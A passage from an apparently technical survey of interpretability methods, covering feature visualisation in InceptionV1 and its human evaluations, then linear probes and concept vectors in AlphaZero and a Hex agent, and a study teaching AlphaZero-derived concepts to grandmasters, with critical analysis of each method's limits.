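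Their most thorough example is a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Feature visualisation of these neurons produces curves. That is only one of seven arguments, and the others do much of the work:

- Photographs that excite a neuron strongly contain curves at the expected orientation, and photographs that excite it moderately contain less perfect ones.
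- Artificial drawings of curves excite it only near that orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners don't excite it strongly.
- When someone rotates a photograph, one neuron gradually falls silent and the neuron for the next orientation takes over.
- The weights that feed the neuron from simpler curve detectors are positive along the shape of a curve, and negative for detectors of the opposite orientation.
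- Later neurons for circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors in the way one would expect.
- When the researchers set all the weights by hand to detect curves, the result behaved much like the original neurons.

The drawings and rotations test intermediate strengths, and the later neurons for circles show where the network uses the information, so this is good evidence for more than presence. Olah and colleagues still could not rule out that a rare second kind of input also excites these neurons. They found similar curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but called this evidence for the third claim anecdotal.

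A car detector in the same network gives a better reason to look beyond individual neurons. In layer 4c, one neuron detects windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car neuron. Anyone who inspected those neurons one by one would find dog detectors that, oddly, also respond to cars, but the car feature is a single direction across them. Olah and colleagues attributed this to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

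Polysemantic neurons also make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between concepts, which nobody can examine separately.

### What the picture leaves open

A successful visualisation shows that a certain pattern excites a unit, but other patterns may excite it too, as in the fur and cat examples. It also doesn't show how the unit responds to a weak or partial version of the pattern, because the method searches only for the strongest response. It therefore tests linearity at only one end of the range over which the score should track the concept's strength.

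Feature visualisation also doesn't show whether the network uses the unit for its task. This is Freiesleben's most serious objection. He asks whether a classifier gets worse at recognising cats when someone removes its "cat" neuron. He draws on work by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, who measured how much the region of a photograph where a unit is active overlaps the region people had marked as, say, an airplane. The best examples they showed overlapped by only about 30%, and they counted any unit with at least 4% overlap as a detector. In follow-up experiments, removing units reduced accuracy on the relevant class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

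Freiesleben concludes that networks probably don't store human concepts in single units. That seems right for most of the units in these studies, but it is a weaker objection to the view that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. One residual network had up to 37 units that matched "airplane", so removing one would leave most of the information in place, but a concept spread over 37 units can still lie along one direction.

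### Testing the pictures on people

If these images explain a unit, people who see them should be able to predict what the unit will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Ten participants saw images that excite a channel strongly and images that excite it least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. With generated images, they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs from the dataset, included as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers came almost four seconds faster.

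In a second experiment, 23 people answered correctly 72% of the time with feature visualisations and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that earlier authors had picked for their clarity were not significantly easier than random ones. Participants also had to judge photographs, which arguably gave photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to tell people how a network behaves on natural images.

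This comparison did not test the main advantage claimed for generated images, that they separate what excites a unit from what merely appears alongside it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took photographs that strongly excite a unit and made two versions of each photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place. Participants chose which version would excite the unit more. Fifty crowd workers in each condition scored about 67% with generated images, 66% to 67% with photographs or other aids, and 60% with no aid. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible would score 63%, without any knowledge of the unit. On this task, generated images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. However, the patches had a fixed size and shape, and may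 have been too crude to isolate the cause in some photographs.

The largest study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine networks. Participants were more accurate with photographs than with generated images in every network, and neither larger networks nor larger datasets made units easier to understand. For two of the networks, the researchers also made the task slightly harder by replacing the most extreme test photographs with ones around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which still activate it very strongly. Accuracy fell close to chance with generated images and dropped sharply with photographs, so people had learned what activates a unit most strongly but little about the rest of its range.

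All three studies tested individual neurons or channels, so the poor result may be partly due to polysemantic units rather than the pictures. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) avoids this problem by evaluating directions that sparse autoencoders extract from newer vision models.

### Pictures that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. They added a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that appear during the search. With a large constant $k$, their circuit amounts to a new unit

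$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F - k(1 - E))$$

For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During visualisation, $E = 0$, so the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The unit therefore detects feathers even though its picture shows a doughnut. Doing this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different trick gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy.

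Few networks will contain such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They generated an image for each class and compared the activations it produced in every layer with those produced by real photographs of that class. A similarity score of 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The test covered only images generated for last-layer units, and images generated for early units, such as curve detectors, might produce activations closer to those of real photographs.

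Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what anyone can reliably infer about a unit from the images that maximise it. The problem arises even for linear units. Suppose two pixels take values between 0 and 1, and one unit computes $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ while another computes $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. Both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical. But at (1, 0) the first outputs 0.9 and the second 0.1. For an arbitrary network, someone who knows both extremes cannot guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint between them. This is a worst-case result, and Borowski's participants did much better than chance on real units. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend the pictures for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them.

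Newer methods try to keep the generated image closer to real ones. Older methods often produce repetitive patterns that people can't recognise, so *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the generated image's statistics to those of real images. This may reduce the mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues measured, but a more realistic image can still show only one of the things that excite the unit.

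*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) replaces the search for an image with a description in words. It feeds a blank white image to a vision-language model, steers the vision part along a direction, and has the language part describe what it "sees". Since the image contains nothing, the description must come from the direction or from the language part's own tendencies. Unlike a maximising image, this method tests how the direction affects later computation, although a blank image with one concept added by hand is also far from anything the model normally processes.

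## Concept vectors in AlphaZero

Feature visualisation changes an image a little at a time, which works poorly for chess because a square either holds a bishop or it doesn't. Researchers who study AlphaZero have therefore worked on its activations directly. McGrath and colleagues started from known human concepts, while Schut and colleagues started from the lines of play that AlphaZero rates highest.

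Chess suits this work because conventional chess engines contain code that computes many human concepts, so researchers can label positions automatically. AlphaZero also learned without seeing any human games, so it must have learned any human concept it represents by playing, whereas an image classifier gets human categories from its training labels.

### The network and the search

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a chess position and the seven positions before it as input. It outputs a probability for every possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of the game's expected result (the value). The search repeatedly follows promising moves to a new position, uses the network to evaluate it, and updates the priority it gives each move. In the training run that McGrath and colleagues studied, AlphaZero repeated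 these steps 800 times before each move.

Training begins with random parameters. AlphaZero plays against itself, and the network learns to predict the result of each game and the move probabilities produced by the search. Because the search looks ahead, its probabilities are usually better than the network's initial estimates. Over a million training steps, the network learns to propose many moves immediately that previously required a search to find.

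The network's trunk has 20 layers. Each layer adds its output to its input and then replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer produces 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, so an activation vector has 16,384 entries. The zeroing applies to each entry separately, so these entries are neurons, and one can't rotate the space freely the way one can in a transformer's residual stream.

### Human chess concepts, layer by layer

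McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games, and removed duplicate positions. For each remaining position, they computed AlphaZero's activations and the values of many concepts. Some concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, and the researchers programmed another 116, including forks, pins, open files and pawn structures. They studied only AlphaZero's network, without its search.

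They trained a separate probe for every combination of concept, layer and saved version of the network. For a concept with continuous values, the probe's weights $w$ and offset $b$ minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w \cdot z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\|w\|_1 + |b|\right)$$

where $z_n$ is the activation vector for position $n$, $c_n$ is the true value of the concept, and $N$ is 100,000 positions. The first term is the average squared error. The second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero, which makes the probe sparse. Without such a penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit accidents of the training positions. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues passed $w \cdot z_n + b$ through a logistic function, which turns it into a probability.

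They scored each probe on positions it had not seen. For continuous concepts, the score is $r^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled the accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

Three controls help interpret these scores. A probe on the raw input shows how much a linear readout can achieve without the network. A probe on the untrained network shows how much of the score comes from spreading the input over more dimensions. McGrath and colleagues also trained probes to predict random labels, and these scored zero everywhere, so the probes could not fit arbitrary labels.

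Many concepts scored low on the input and the untrained network but high on the trained one. Stockfish's total score, which combines all its judgements about a position, was very hard to predict early in training. Its $r^2$ began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps it exceeded 0.75 after layer 10. Many other concepts started to become decodable at around 32,000 steps. In later versions of the network, concept scores typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. A second training run from a different random start gave very similar results.

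Probe accuracy rises with depth partly because of the architecture. Each convolution in the trunk passes information only between neighbouring squares, so it takes several layers to connect a bishop with a queen at the far end of its diagonal. A probe for "can capture the opponent's queen" will therefore miss distant captures in the early layers, even if the network has learned the concept well.

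For one concept, whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, probe accuracy kept rising through the whole trunk. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network itself calculates at least one move ahead rather than leaving all calculation to the search. Its training encourages this, since the network has to predict the outcome of a search without running it.

Other concepts became less decodable in later layers, including Stockfish's imbalance score, its assessment of threats and the difference in piece count. The network may use the information in an intermediate step and then discard it, or it may keep it in a nonlinear form. A linear probe can't distinguish between the two. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in a very different chess network, a transformer with 270 million parameters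 that plays at grandmaster level. Early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in deeper layers. The paper describes the deeper representations as alien, but the accuracies alone can't establish that, because the familiar concepts might still be there in a nonlinear form.

Low scores can also result from the probe's design. Suppose for each square, one neuron is active when the opponent's queen stands there and can be captured. A linear probe could read the concept perfectly by giving all 64 neurons a positive weight. But the sparsity penalty grows with each weight added, so the probe may keep weights only for the squares where players most often lose their queens. McGrath and colleagues suspect the penalty contributed to the poor results for pawn concepts, since there are more pawns on the board than any other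 kind of piece.

Even a good probe may detect something slightly different from the concept it is meant to predict. McGrath and colleagues looked at the test positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its most extreme errors. In all 12 of those where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches through a sequence of captures before it evaluates the result, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's network does, because its search may stop halfway through an exchange. The probe's direction therefore seems to represent something closer to AlphaZero's assessment than to Stockfish's.

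More positions from the same games don't expose such a confounder, just as more photographs taken in snow wouldn't reveal that the husky classifier relies on snow. Editing the board to separate the confounder from the concept is hard because one edit can change several concepts. Moving a piece to remove a threat, for example, may also put a king in check. One could change the activations instead, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this may push the network into states it never normally reaches. They tried neither, so their results show which concepts are present in linear form but not which ones AlphaZero uses.

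### Encoding and using concepts in Hex

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, added behavioural tests to the probes in a study of an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and the first to connect their own two opposite edges wins. The study used nine patterns from guides for new players. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player can still connect the pieces by taking the other.

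To train the probes, Lovering and colleagues generated about 2,500 boards per pattern. The boards without the pattern had the same pieces in scattered positions. As a control, they applied the same random rearrangement of cells to every board. The rearranged boards contain the same information, but the patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. The difference in a probe's accuracy between the real and rearranged boards measures how much the network's knowledge of Hex helps the probe. By the end of the network's training, probes for most of the patterns were clearly more accurate on the real boards.

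The behavioural tests used 100 boards per pattern. For seven of the patterns, Lovering and colleagues arranged the board so that the agent would win if it responded correctly and lose otherwise. In a test of the bridge, for example, the opponent takes one of the two cells and is about to complete a winning chain. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven patterns to win.

The complete agent began to pass the tests about halfway through training, while the accuracy of the probes was still at its starting level. It passed more often with search than with the network's policy alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search finds the patterns first and the network learns them later, by imitating the search. So for some time the agent played correctly without a linear representation that the probes could detect, because the search could calculate the right cell. Good play is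 therefore weak evidence that the network has a concept, and an accurate probe does little to show that the agent uses it.

The other two patterns concern cells that a player should leave alone, such as "dead" cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them. The trained agent still made these useless moves in 25% of the tests, and the probes for these patterns were also less accurate. But the agent may make such moves because its training rewards winning and not winning quickly, rather than because it lacks the concepts. In one position already won, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Knowledge of dead cells is useful to a person who wants to finish the game, but it helps little with the task the agent was trained on.

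How well probes detected a pattern also depended on the layer. When a pattern was already connected to the edges, so that completing it would win the game, probes detected it best in the final layers. They detected the same pattern elsewhere on the board best in the middle layers. So a claim about a concept's direction has to specify the layer and the kind of position, even for a concept as simple as the bridge.

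Even together, the two kinds of test don't establish that the agent's play depends on the directions the probes found. Lovering and colleagues point out that they did not check whether the agent misplays a pattern on the same boards where the network fails to recognise it. All seven winning tests could also be described as "interrupt the chain that is about to win", so an agent with only that general rule might pass many of them. The agent did somewhat better on some patterns than on others, which suggests that the patterns themselves matter to some extent.

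### Finding a vector by optimisation

Both of these studies needed a list of concepts in advance. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that nobody had listed, so they needed a method that worked without labels, which they first checked on labelled concepts. They call a concept static if it is present in a single position and dynamic if it appears only over a sequence of positions.

For a static concept, they take positions where the concept is present and positions where it is absent. Let $z_i^+$ be the activations for the former and $z_j^-$ the activations for the latter. The method then looks for the vector $v$ that solves

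$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_i^+ \ge v \cdot z_j^-$$

for the pairs in the training data. In words, the vector must score positions with the concept at least as high as positions without it, and among all the vectors that do so, the method chooses the one whose entries have the smallest total size. This is a convex optimisation problem, which means that any local minimum is also a global one, so standard software can solve it reliably.

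However, setting every entry of $v$ to zero solves the problem as printed. Both sides of each inequality are then zero, so all the conditions hold, and no vector has a smaller norm. Schut and colleagues repeat the inequality in the appendix of the 2023 paper and in the journal article, both times without a margin or a condition on the vector's length. The vectors in their experiments were clearly not zero, so the computation must have included some further condition.

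The usual remedy is to require the positive score to exceed the negative one by a fixed margin, such as 1. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that there are two pairs of positions. In the first pair, the activations with the concept exceed those without it by (2, 1), and in the second pair by (3, 1). The problem becomes

$$\min_v |v_1| + |v_2| \quad \text{such that} \quad 2v_1 + v_2 \ge 1 \ \text{ and } \ 3v_1 + v_2 \ge 1$$

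The solution is $v = (0.5, 0)$, with norm 0.5. The differences score 1 and 1.5, so both conditions hold. No smaller norm is possible, because $2v_1 + v_2$ is at most twice the norm. A margin of 2 would give $(1, 0)$, so the size of the margin doesn't affect the direction.

The second neuron also separates both pairs, since the vector (0, 1) meets the conditions, but that vector has an L1 norm of 1. The method leaves the second neuron out because the first achieves the same result with a smaller weight. Minimising the vector's ordinary length instead would give (0.4, 0.2), which uses both neurons. Schut and colleagues use the L1 norm as a stand-in for minimality because it produces sparse vectors.

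It's a rough stand-in, because the choice of vector depends on the scale of the neurons. If the second neuron's values were four times as large, the differences would be (2, 4) and (3, 4), and the solution would switch to (0, 0.25). The next layer could undo this change of scale, as in the toy layer, so the smallest vector isn't necessarily the one that matters most to the network's later computations.

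The journal article also gives a simpler condition for labelled concepts, that $v \cdot z \ge 0$ for each position where the concept is present. In AlphaZero's trunk, this condition alone would exclude very little, because activations there are never negative and any vector without negative entries satisfies it for every concept. The comparison with positions that lack the concept makes the vector specific to that concept.

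### Concepts from lines of play

For dynamic concepts, the search tree takes the place of human labels. Schut and colleagues assume that when AlphaZero chooses one line of play over another, it does so because of some concept, and they look for a direction that distinguishes the two lines. The procedure has four steps:

1. Go through AlphaZero's games and select positions where two versions of the network, which differ by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, disagree about the best move. This favours knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late in training.
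2. Run the search from each position. Take the line that AlphaZero considers best and an inferior line, which the search visited less often or valued less. Discard the pair if the two lines are about equally good.
3. Record the network's activations at every depth $t$ of both lines, and find the vector with the smallest L1 norm such that $v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^-$ at every depth, where the plus sign marks the chosen line.
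4. Add further inferior lines that branch off after one move, two moves and so on, and require the chosen line to score at least as high as these too.

If the concept concerns only the player to move, the inequalities apply only at every second depth. Because of the branches in the fourth step, fewer vectors satisfy all the conditions. Schut and colleagues hope this reduces noise and makes the vector less likely to mix unrelated concepts.

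The inequality in the third step suits plans that bring about more of something, such as active pieces. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality. This only changes the sign of the solution, so both cases give the same line through latent space. The optimisation doesn't distinguish between AlphaZero seeking one thing and avoiding its opposite.

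A solution can exist even when the lines have no concept in common, because a single starting position provides far fewer comparisons than the 16,384 dimensions of a layer. As long as none of the differences between the lines is a weighted sum of the others, some vector gives every difference a score of exactly 1. Many of the vectors may therefore describe only one position, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. A vector is interesting only if it also separates good lines from bad ones in positions that were not used to find it. Schut and colleagues call such positions prototypes and use them for teaching. They keep only the vectors whose prototypes help a weaker version of AlphaZero learn.

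Another possibility is that a concept vector simply tracks how well the player to move is doing, rather than any specific concept. AlphaZero picks the line it values most, so such a vector could satisfy the conditions in nearly every position and generalise extremely well without representing any new idea. The teaching test gives some protection, because it compares the prototypes with ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games, and the prototypes of such a general vector would hardly differ from them.

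### Tests on known concepts

For labelled concepts, Schut and colleagues checked how often the inequalities held on new data. They report averages of about 0.99 for concepts about which pieces are on the board, 0.92 for strategic themes and 0.76 for Stockfish's concepts. A random direction would be right half the time on average in a single comparison between two positions. The method often needed only a few examples, which makes it less likely that the vectors merely fit peculiarities of a large training set.

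The three results are not equally informative. The figure for pieces mainly confirms that the optimisation works, since the input already encodes the position of every piece, and McGrath and colleagues could read piece counts from it directly. The result for strategic themes is more impressive, because they can't be identified simply by counting pieces. The average for Stockfish's concepts combines very different results for individual concepts. This fits the earlier probing results, in which some of Stockfish's judgements were easy to read from AlphaZero's later layers and others were hard.

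These tests check only the order of the scores in each pair. If a vector gives the better line 5 and the worse line 4 in one game, and 2 and 1 in another, it ranks both pairs correctly, but no single threshold separates the good lines from the bad ones. The scores also may not increase in step with the strength of the concept. A linear representation in the full sense requires more than correct ordering, and the probes of McGrath and colleagues tested for it more strictly because they had to predict actual values.

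Schut and colleagues used a form of steering they call concept amplification to test whether the vectors affect play. They took puzzles that illustrate a known concept, shifted the network's activations towards the concept's vector and checked whether the network found the right move more often. It did, so later layers respond to the direction in a way that helps with the relevant task. A vector could still have a more general effect, such as making the network's play more aggressive, which would help with many kinds of puzzle. A vector that carries one specific concept should help much less on puzzles with a different theme.

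None of these tests could have shown that a concept is nonlinear, because the optimisation can only return directions. If the network stores a concept in another way, the optimisation will either produce a poor vector or miss the concept, as Schut and colleagues concede. Their results show that AlphaZero contains useful directions, which supports the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, but they don't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge has this form.

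The method also assumes that a single concept explains each plan. If the chosen line improves both king safety and rook mobility, a vector for either concept, or a mixture of the two, can satisfy the inequalities. Minimizing the L1 norm then selects the vector with the smallest weights, which may not represent what led AlphaZero to choose the line.

### Are the concepts new?

The concepts are probably advanced, because they come from positions on which a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagree, but grandmasters might already know them. To check this, Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with games between human grandmasters. They ran 17,184 positions from each set of games through the AlphaZero network, stacked each set's activation vectors into a matrix and calculated its rank, which is the number of independent directions the vectors span.

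| Part of the network | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 (end of the trunk) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 (policy) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

At layer 19, AlphaZero's games span 412 more dimensions than the human games, or about 5% more. Schut and colleagues took this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. They ruled out more varied positions in AlphaZero's games as the explanation, because the rank of the input is slightly lower for those games than for the human ones. They searched for concept vectors in layers 19 and 23, where the gap is largest.

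That argument is weaker than it looks, because new combinations of familiar properties can also raise the rank. Suppose an input has two yes-or-no properties, $x$ and $y$. In one collection of games, each property occurs only without the other, giving the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). A second collection also includes (1, 1), where the properties occur together. Both collections have rank 2. If a layer adds a third number, the product $xy$, the first collection still has rank 2, but the second has rank 3. The extra dimension reflects a combination of familiar properties that occurs in only one of the collections. Something similar could account for the 412 dimensions, since AlphaZero's games are longer than human ones and may reach more unusual positions.

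Rank is also a poor measure of how many concepts a network represents. A network that uses superposition stores more concepts than it has dimensions, and some dimensions may reflect details unrelated to any concept. At layer 20, rank can't distinguish the two collections because both reach the maximum.

To decide whether an individual vector is new, Schut and colleagues calculate how well each collection can reconstruct it. They take the $k$ main directions of the human games, $u_1^h, \dots, u_k^h$, and the $k$ main directions of AlphaZero's games, $u_1^a, \dots, u_k^a$. The novelty score is the difference between the two reconstruction errors:

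$$\min_{\beta}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\|^2$$

For example, let $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let the main direction be $(1, 0)$ for human games and $(0, 1)$ for AlphaZero's. With $k = 1$, the human direction reproduces only the 0.6, leaving a squared error of 0.64, while AlphaZero's direction reproduces only the 0.8, leaving 0.36. The score is the difference, 0.28, and because it is positive, it is evidence of novelty. Using the same $k$ for both collections ensures that AlphaZero's games don't produce a lower error merely because they span more dimensions. Schut and colleagues accepted a vector only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the teaching test.

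A positive score can be very small, though, and it means only that the vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, not that it is missing from human games. The comparison also favours AlphaZero because the vectors come from positions in its own games. Human games are an imperfect record of human knowledge, since a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in games because strong opponents prevent it. The activations for the human games also come from AlphaZero's network, so they show how AlphaZero represents those positions, not how the players thought about them.

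Schut and colleagues accept that novelty in chess is partly subjective, because almost any advanced idea resembles known ones such as sacrifices or long-term weaknesses. They also built a graph that links the new vectors to labelled concepts, based on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. One of the new vectors was connected to "space", the amount of the board a player controls, and to "recapture", both of which every club player knows. The novelty may be in when AlphaZero applies them and how it combines them. If so, the vector might represent a new combination of familiar units instead of a new unit.

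## Teaching a concept to another learner

Schut and colleagues showed another learner examples of a concept and checked whether the learner then chose better moves in new positions. They added this test, which most studies of concept vectors skip, because a vector can separate AlphaZero's preferred lines from inferior ones without containing anything that would help anyone play better.

### A weaker network as the student

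The teaching examples are prototypes, which are positions selected using the concept's vector. For labelled concepts that are visible in a single position, Schut and colleagues took the 2.5% of positions that scored highest along the vector. For the newly discovered concepts, which concern lines of play, they ran AlphaZero's search from each position in a collection and kept the position if the chosen line scored at least as high along the vector as an inferior line at every depth. Positions that barely pass this test count as much as those that pass easily, so a prototype of a new concept isn't necessarily a strong example of it.

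The student was an earlier saved version of AlphaZero's network. It had to understand chess without already knowing the concept, so Schut and colleagues chose the latest version that agreed with the final network, the teacher, on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, and adjusted the student's parameters to minimise

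$$\sum_{x} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(x), \pi_s(x)\big)$$

over the training positions $x$. Here $\pi_t(x)$ and $\pi_s(x)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each move, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose that a position has two sensible moves, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1 while the student gives them 0.5 each. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, it falls to about 0.04. The student never receives the concept vector, only positions and the teacher's move probabilities.

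Training on any of a stronger player's positions might help a student, so Schut and colleagues also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They tested both groups on unseen prototypes and on random positions. On unseen prototypes, the students trained on prototypes agreed with the teacher much more often than the other group. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the prototype-trained students reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play.

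Students trained on prototypes also did better on the random positions than students trained on random positions. This makes it less clear that the prototypes taught one specific concept. They may simply be better teaching material, for example because one plan in them is clearly best. An experiment could separate these explanations by training a student on one concept's prototypes and testing it on another's. If the prototypes teach a specific concept, the student should improve most on the concept it studied.

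Schut and colleagues removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors because the student already knew the concepts. They attribute this to their choice of student, so the figure doesn't measure how often teaching failed. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would remain, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty test. The study therefore supports claims about a small, selected group of vectors, not about AlphaZero's directions in general.

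### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then taught some of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. Each grandmaster worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best lines. In the third, they solved four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

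The 2023 paper gives the results as percentages, and the journal version gives the number of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 11 |

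The journal version lists the fourth grandmaster's score after teaching as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points listed beside it matches 7 of 16, which is also consistent with the earlier paper. Either way, the fourth grandmaster solved one more puzzle after teaching, and the first grandmaster accounts for almost half of the total gain.

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The average is right, since a net gain of 11 puzzles over 13 concepts is 0.85 per concept, but the smallest standard error these counts allow is about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of the 7 that the published figures imply. This is still some evidence of improvement, but nobody outside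 the team can check it further because the individual answers are private.

In one successful case, a grandmaster solved 0 of 4 puzzles on a concept before the lesson and 2 of 4 after it. In one of the puzzles before the lesson, the grandmaster played a natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated the bishop to e3. In the line that followed, White gave up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This works because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. Without that pawn move, White would be losing. The grandmaster called another of AlphaZero's plans for the same concept useful but "not natural".

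Teaching didn't always help. For another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues mention overthinking and uninformative puzzles as possible reasons for such results. In one case, a grandmaster disputed that AlphaZero's move was right.

### Luck, practice and matching moves

All four grandmasters received the lesson, so there was no control group to show how much their scores would have risen without it. Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles to the first and third phases at random, which prevents deliberate bias but doesn't make the two sets equally hard. With four puzzles per concept in each phase, luck matters a lot. Suppose the grandmaster in the example above could have solved exactly two of that concept's eight puzzles without teaching. Both would land in the third phase in 15 of the 70 possible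 splits, so the score would go from 0 to 2 about 21% of the time.

Luck of this kind is a less plausible explanation for the total. The grandmasters solved 37 of the 104 puzzles. If they would have solved the same 37 regardless of the phase, a random split would put 24 or more of them in the third phase only about 2% of the time. So something probably changed between the phases, but it may not have been the grandmasters' knowledge of the concepts.

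The grandmasters may have learned to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and argue that players of this strength already look for such moves, but they don't know how large the effect was. To test this, a control group could have studied AlphaZero's lines in ordinary positions between the two tests, as some of the student networks did. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a chess-teaching experiment with a related control. Learners practised forks and pins with recommended moves and received either no explanation, a placebo explanation or one they could act on, then took a test.

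Matching AlphaZero's move is also an indirect measure of understanding. A player can choose the move for a different reason, or understand the plan and still prefer another good move. The grandmasters never saw concept labels for the puzzles, so they could have learned a few useful ideas from individual puzzles without seeing what the puzzles had in common. Their comments, such as "very nice idea which is hard to spot", mostly concern particular plans.

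*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which a person predicts the value of the machine's concept on new examples. The paper recommends measuring performance on a task, such as a player's Elo rating, only when researchers can't obtain the concept's true value. For AlphaZero, they can compute that value from the concept's vector. They could show a grandmaster pairs of plans and ask which one scores higher along the vector. A grandmaster who guessed would be right half the time, and doing better than that would be much harder to explain by a general taste for surprising moves.

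Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), a later paper that Been Kim also co-wrote, is less cautious. It says that the concepts were "successfully taught" and that this showed them to be "alien, but learnable". The scores are consistent with that claim but do not establish it.

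### New words for language models

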